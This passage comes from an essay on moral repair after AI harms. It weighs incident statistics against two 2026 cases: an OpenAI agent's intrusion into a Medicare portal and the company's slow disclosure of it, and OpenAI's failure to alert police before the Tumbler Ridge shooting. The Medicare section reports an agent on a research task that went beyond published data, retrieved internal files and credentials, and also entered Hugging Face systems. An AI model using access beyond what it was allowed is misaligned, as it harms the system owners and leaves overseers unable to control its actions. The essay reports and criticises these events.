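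Vives-Gabriel and colleagues recommend that companies follow strict principles about the process of repair and leave the outcome open. A company should approach the people it harmed in good faith and let them help decide what would put things right, because victims of the same wrong may need different things. A developer following this advice would not treat the retraining as a complete response before anyone had spoken to Ana. It would also have reason to avoid a common kind of settlement, in which a company pays the injured person never to discuss the incident. Ana might accept this because she needs the money, but if the developer notified nobody else, the woman with the list on the kitchen wall would never learn that the dose was wrong.

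## What developers have done after incidents

Records of real incidents give some idea of how often companies make the kind of amends that Ana's developer could make.

### A count of 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* covers 1,060 incidents that volunteers had entered before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection based mainly on press reports. It sorts responses to the incidents into ten kinds, grouped under four goals. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the material on each incident and marked which responses had occurred. In a sample of 200 that people also coded, the model judged correctly 87% of the time whether a response had occurred.

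| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines and other penalties (10.8%), compensation (6.1%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal of content or products (11.4%), design changes (10.6%), new laws or policies (7.5%), discontinued products (4.4%) |

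The researchers counted every public statement by those responsible as acknowledgment, including denials and justifications. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was to blame, and the researchers counted this too. The share of incidents in which someone acknowledged a wrong in Walker's sense must therefore be below 51%.

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents, changed a system's design in 109 and paid compensation in 53. The researchers don't report how often these responses occurred together. But when responses by others are included, 112 incidents led to a design change and only 65 to compensation, so at least 47 led to a design change with no recorded compensation. The researchers also found almost no evidence that companies consulted the people harmed about what to do.

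The records are incomplete because press reports mostly cover prominent cases and miss much of what companies do privately. They would not include a secret settlement or a silent retraining like the one in Ana's case. Compensation and corrective training were therefore probably more common in these incidents than the figures show.

A model coded the responses, which adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked its coding of each kind of response on only 20 incidents, and it got 16 right for compensation and 16 for design changes. The check was so small that the decimals in 6.1% and 10.6% mean little. Still, coding errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 51% of incidents with a statement and the 6% with compensation.

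The study's table classifies the removal of content and products as reform, but its text discusses it under remedy. The 28% for reform must include removals, because the other three responses in that category account for at most 238 incidents, or 22%. If removals counted as remedy instead, remedy could reach 26% and overtake reform. Removal can fit either category, since taking down a fake nude both helps the woman it depicts and stops other people from finding it.

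### OpenAI and the Australian government websites

Totals like these can't show what a response was like for the people who received it. One incident from 2026 is unusually well documented.

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model was an agent, able to take actions such as searching websites as well as produce text. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had assigned it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The company's agents also retrieved data from other Australian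 government websites, though some of that data was public.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The access happened early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing old training and test runs, which it had started doing after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12, but the company didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10. It used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australian officials caused some of the delay, but much less than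 OpenAI did.

OpenAI published a written apology on September 29. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and began by apologizing again. "We should have handled our responsibilities better. We are sorry," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The committee had wanted to hear from Sam Altman, but he declined.

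Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects of the incident as minor but still called it "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Both can be true, since a complaint doesn't require an injury. Ben also had a complaint, although he never took the wrong dose. Australia complained about the access and about the delay in being told of it, and only the complaint about access concerned something a model did.

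### Technical measures and relational ones

OpenAI could respond to the access itself as engineers respond to any malfunction. Kwon told the committee that the company would add monitoring when it trains new models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI also held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety tests. The company could also tighten limits on what an agent can reach over a network.

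The measures The Straits Times reported from the hearing did not include retraining. Retraining the model that had entered the portal would have done little for anyone outside OpenAI, because nobody outside the company was using it. Any benefit to others would have to come from training later models to stop when a website doesn't let them in. Services Australia, the agency the model had intruded on, had to investigate and secure its own portal, so it did part of the technical repair itself.

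OpenAI's other measures were directed at people. Kwon promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately in future and keep them updated. It was also searching its records back to November 2025 for other incidents, a search that it said covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Information Age reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations around the world by the time of the hearing. The search is technical, but much of its value is relational, because OpenAI can't apologize to people until it knows who they are. Notifying them also lets them complain. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late, but Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the access without it.

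OpenAI also told the committee that it would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents. Its competitor Anthropic agreed, and both acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Supporting such a law makes an assurance of non-recurrence more credible, because the company accepts that others may punish it for breaking its word. However, OpenAI gave up little by supporting the law, since the government was already considering one.

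Other offers are harder to classify. OpenAI promised a task force that would include independent Australian experts, and credits from one of its own funds to help Australian organizations improve their cyber defenses. The credits could be useful, but they may also bring OpenAI new customers by introducing organizations to its products. At the hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. He was probably right, but the advice was poorly timed coming from a company that had just apologized for an intrusion.

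### "A technical situation"

Kwon has admitted that OpenAI staff saw "a technical situation" when they found the incident, and the company's first email to Services Australia reads that way. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", said what its model had been able to reach, and offered to brief the agency's security team. An independent researcher who had noticed a weakness in the portal might have written something similar. OpenAI did make clear that its model had used the weakness, but it sent the email to an inbox for tips, as though the main purpose was to help the agency fix its software.

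Kwon said OpenAI waited four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. That is good practice when engineers diagnose a fault, but Services Australia was entitled to know what had happened on its own systems, and each week of silence added to the wrong. Kwon told the committee that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

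Partial information may turn out to be wrong. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let people into a system. In a statement published on September 29, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. Someone who gives early notice therefore also has to correct any errors in it openly, and the regular updates Kwon promised would give OpenAI a way to do so.

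The way a company gives notice can also show how seriously it takes the other party. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he knew about the incident by then, he could have mentioned it at that meeting. Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The notice still has value because, unlike Grok's apology, it came from the company, so Australians can hold OpenAI to it.

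### What the Australian government did

On November 10, Albanese published 18 recommendations from a review by several government agencies and accepted all of them. They include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and exploring a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Albanese also announced a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the necessary legislation in 2027.

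In Walker's terms, the government is reinstating a standard, but it must first write much of that standard because no law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government kept the review's findings to itself, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The ministers said publicly that "the disclosure was inadequate", but without the findings, Australians can't compare OpenAI's account of the incident with their government's. Secrecy may well be justified for the details of how the model got in, but it is harder to justify for a chronology of who knew what and when, much of which came out only after a senator asked for the documents.

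### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had already apologized that year over a much worse incident. On February 10, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and young brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and took her own life. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account because of what she had written there, but it had not told the police.

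Much of the rest is disputed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for planning an attack, that safety staff recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled them to protect its reputation. The plaintiffs also say that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, was in charge of the decision. Kwon has called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and has denied that the people responsible don't prioritize safety. The killer opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the shooting, according to Dnews' *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

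If the plaintiffs are right about the flag, the detection software worked as intended, and the failure came when people decided how to respond to its warning. Corrective training could not have improved that decision. The plaintiffs' lawyer also says that the chatbot helped to plan the murders. According to ORIGO's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026), the province objects that ChatGPT assumes its users are acting in good faith, and wants it to end some violent conversations automatically. A developer could address those complaints by retraining the model or adding filters, but the question of why nobody called the police would remain.

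OpenAI says it has strengthened its rules for detecting threats and informing the authorities. This is the kind of reform that Wilburn wants, but outsiders can't easily check it. Engineers can run a retrained model on thousands of prompts, but a company rarely faces a decision like this one. Reporting every violent conversation would send the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting. The province wants independent checks of OpenAI's safety practices, which would help.

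In April, Altman published an open letter to the people of Tumbler Ridge apologizing for not alerting the police, according to Point.md's *Autoritățile din Columbia Britanică au dat în judecată OpenAI*. By some standards this was a better apology than Kwon's in October, because it came from the chief executive and was for a specific failure. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called Altman's apology "grossly insufficient".

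One injured student's family had sued in March, and other families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April. In September, teachers and students who had been at the school filed 30 more. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued OpenAI too, for costs that include a new school, because the old one never reopened after the shooting and its demolition began in August. On September 18, Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' cases.

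Asking a court to dismiss a case doesn't withdraw an apology. OpenAI may sincerely regret its decision and still believe that the law did not oblige it to call the police, and the court may agree. Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reports that the plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision as well as money. If the court dismisses the cases early, the plaintiffs lose one way to find out why nobody warned them. OpenAI could explain this to them whether or not it owes them damages, and on Kiener's account of answerability it should, even if the decision was reasonable at the time.

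### The two cases and Walker's six tasks

The ratings below use Walker's account of moral repair to compare the two responses. They are judgments based on the public record up to the end of November 2026 for Australia and September 2026 for Tumbler Ridge.

| Walker's task | Australian websites | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Placing responsibility | Mostly done: OpenAI accepts responsibility for the access and the late notice | Disputed: OpenAI admits it didn't alert the police, but contests who decided and why |
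| Acknowledging and addressing the wrong and the harm | Mostly done: two apologies, and little known harm to compensate | Partly done: an apology, but redress depends on the courts |
| Reinstating moral standards | Under way: the government plans a reporting law and a regulator | Partly done: OpenAI has new procedures, and the province wants a court to order more |
| Creating or restoring trust | Begun: OpenAI has searched its records and promised faster notice | Little progress: by Eby's account, OpenAI left mediation |
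| Encouraging hope | Unclear | Little sign of it |
| Reconnecting the parties | Partly done: OpenAI and the government are still talking | Not done: the parties are opponents in court |

The ratings for trust and hope are the least certain, because a company's announcements are only indirect evidence of either. A survey in August found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but it covered AI in general and took place before the public knew about the Medicare incident. The public's attitude also can't be inferred from the government's, because Australia wants American AI companies to invest there, which gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI that a Medicare patient may not share.

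We also can't conclude from the table that OpenAI had learned between April and October how to make amends, because the Australian case was much easier. Nobody had died, the files contained no known patient records, and the government did not expect to prosecute. In Tumbler Ridge, anything the company admits could cost it a great deal in court, and no response could restore what the families lost. A company's willingness to acknowledge a wrong when little is at stake is weak evidence of what it will do in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

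The promise of faster notice will be easier to judge, because if another OpenAI agent gets into an Australian system, officials can count how many days the company took to notify them after discovering it.
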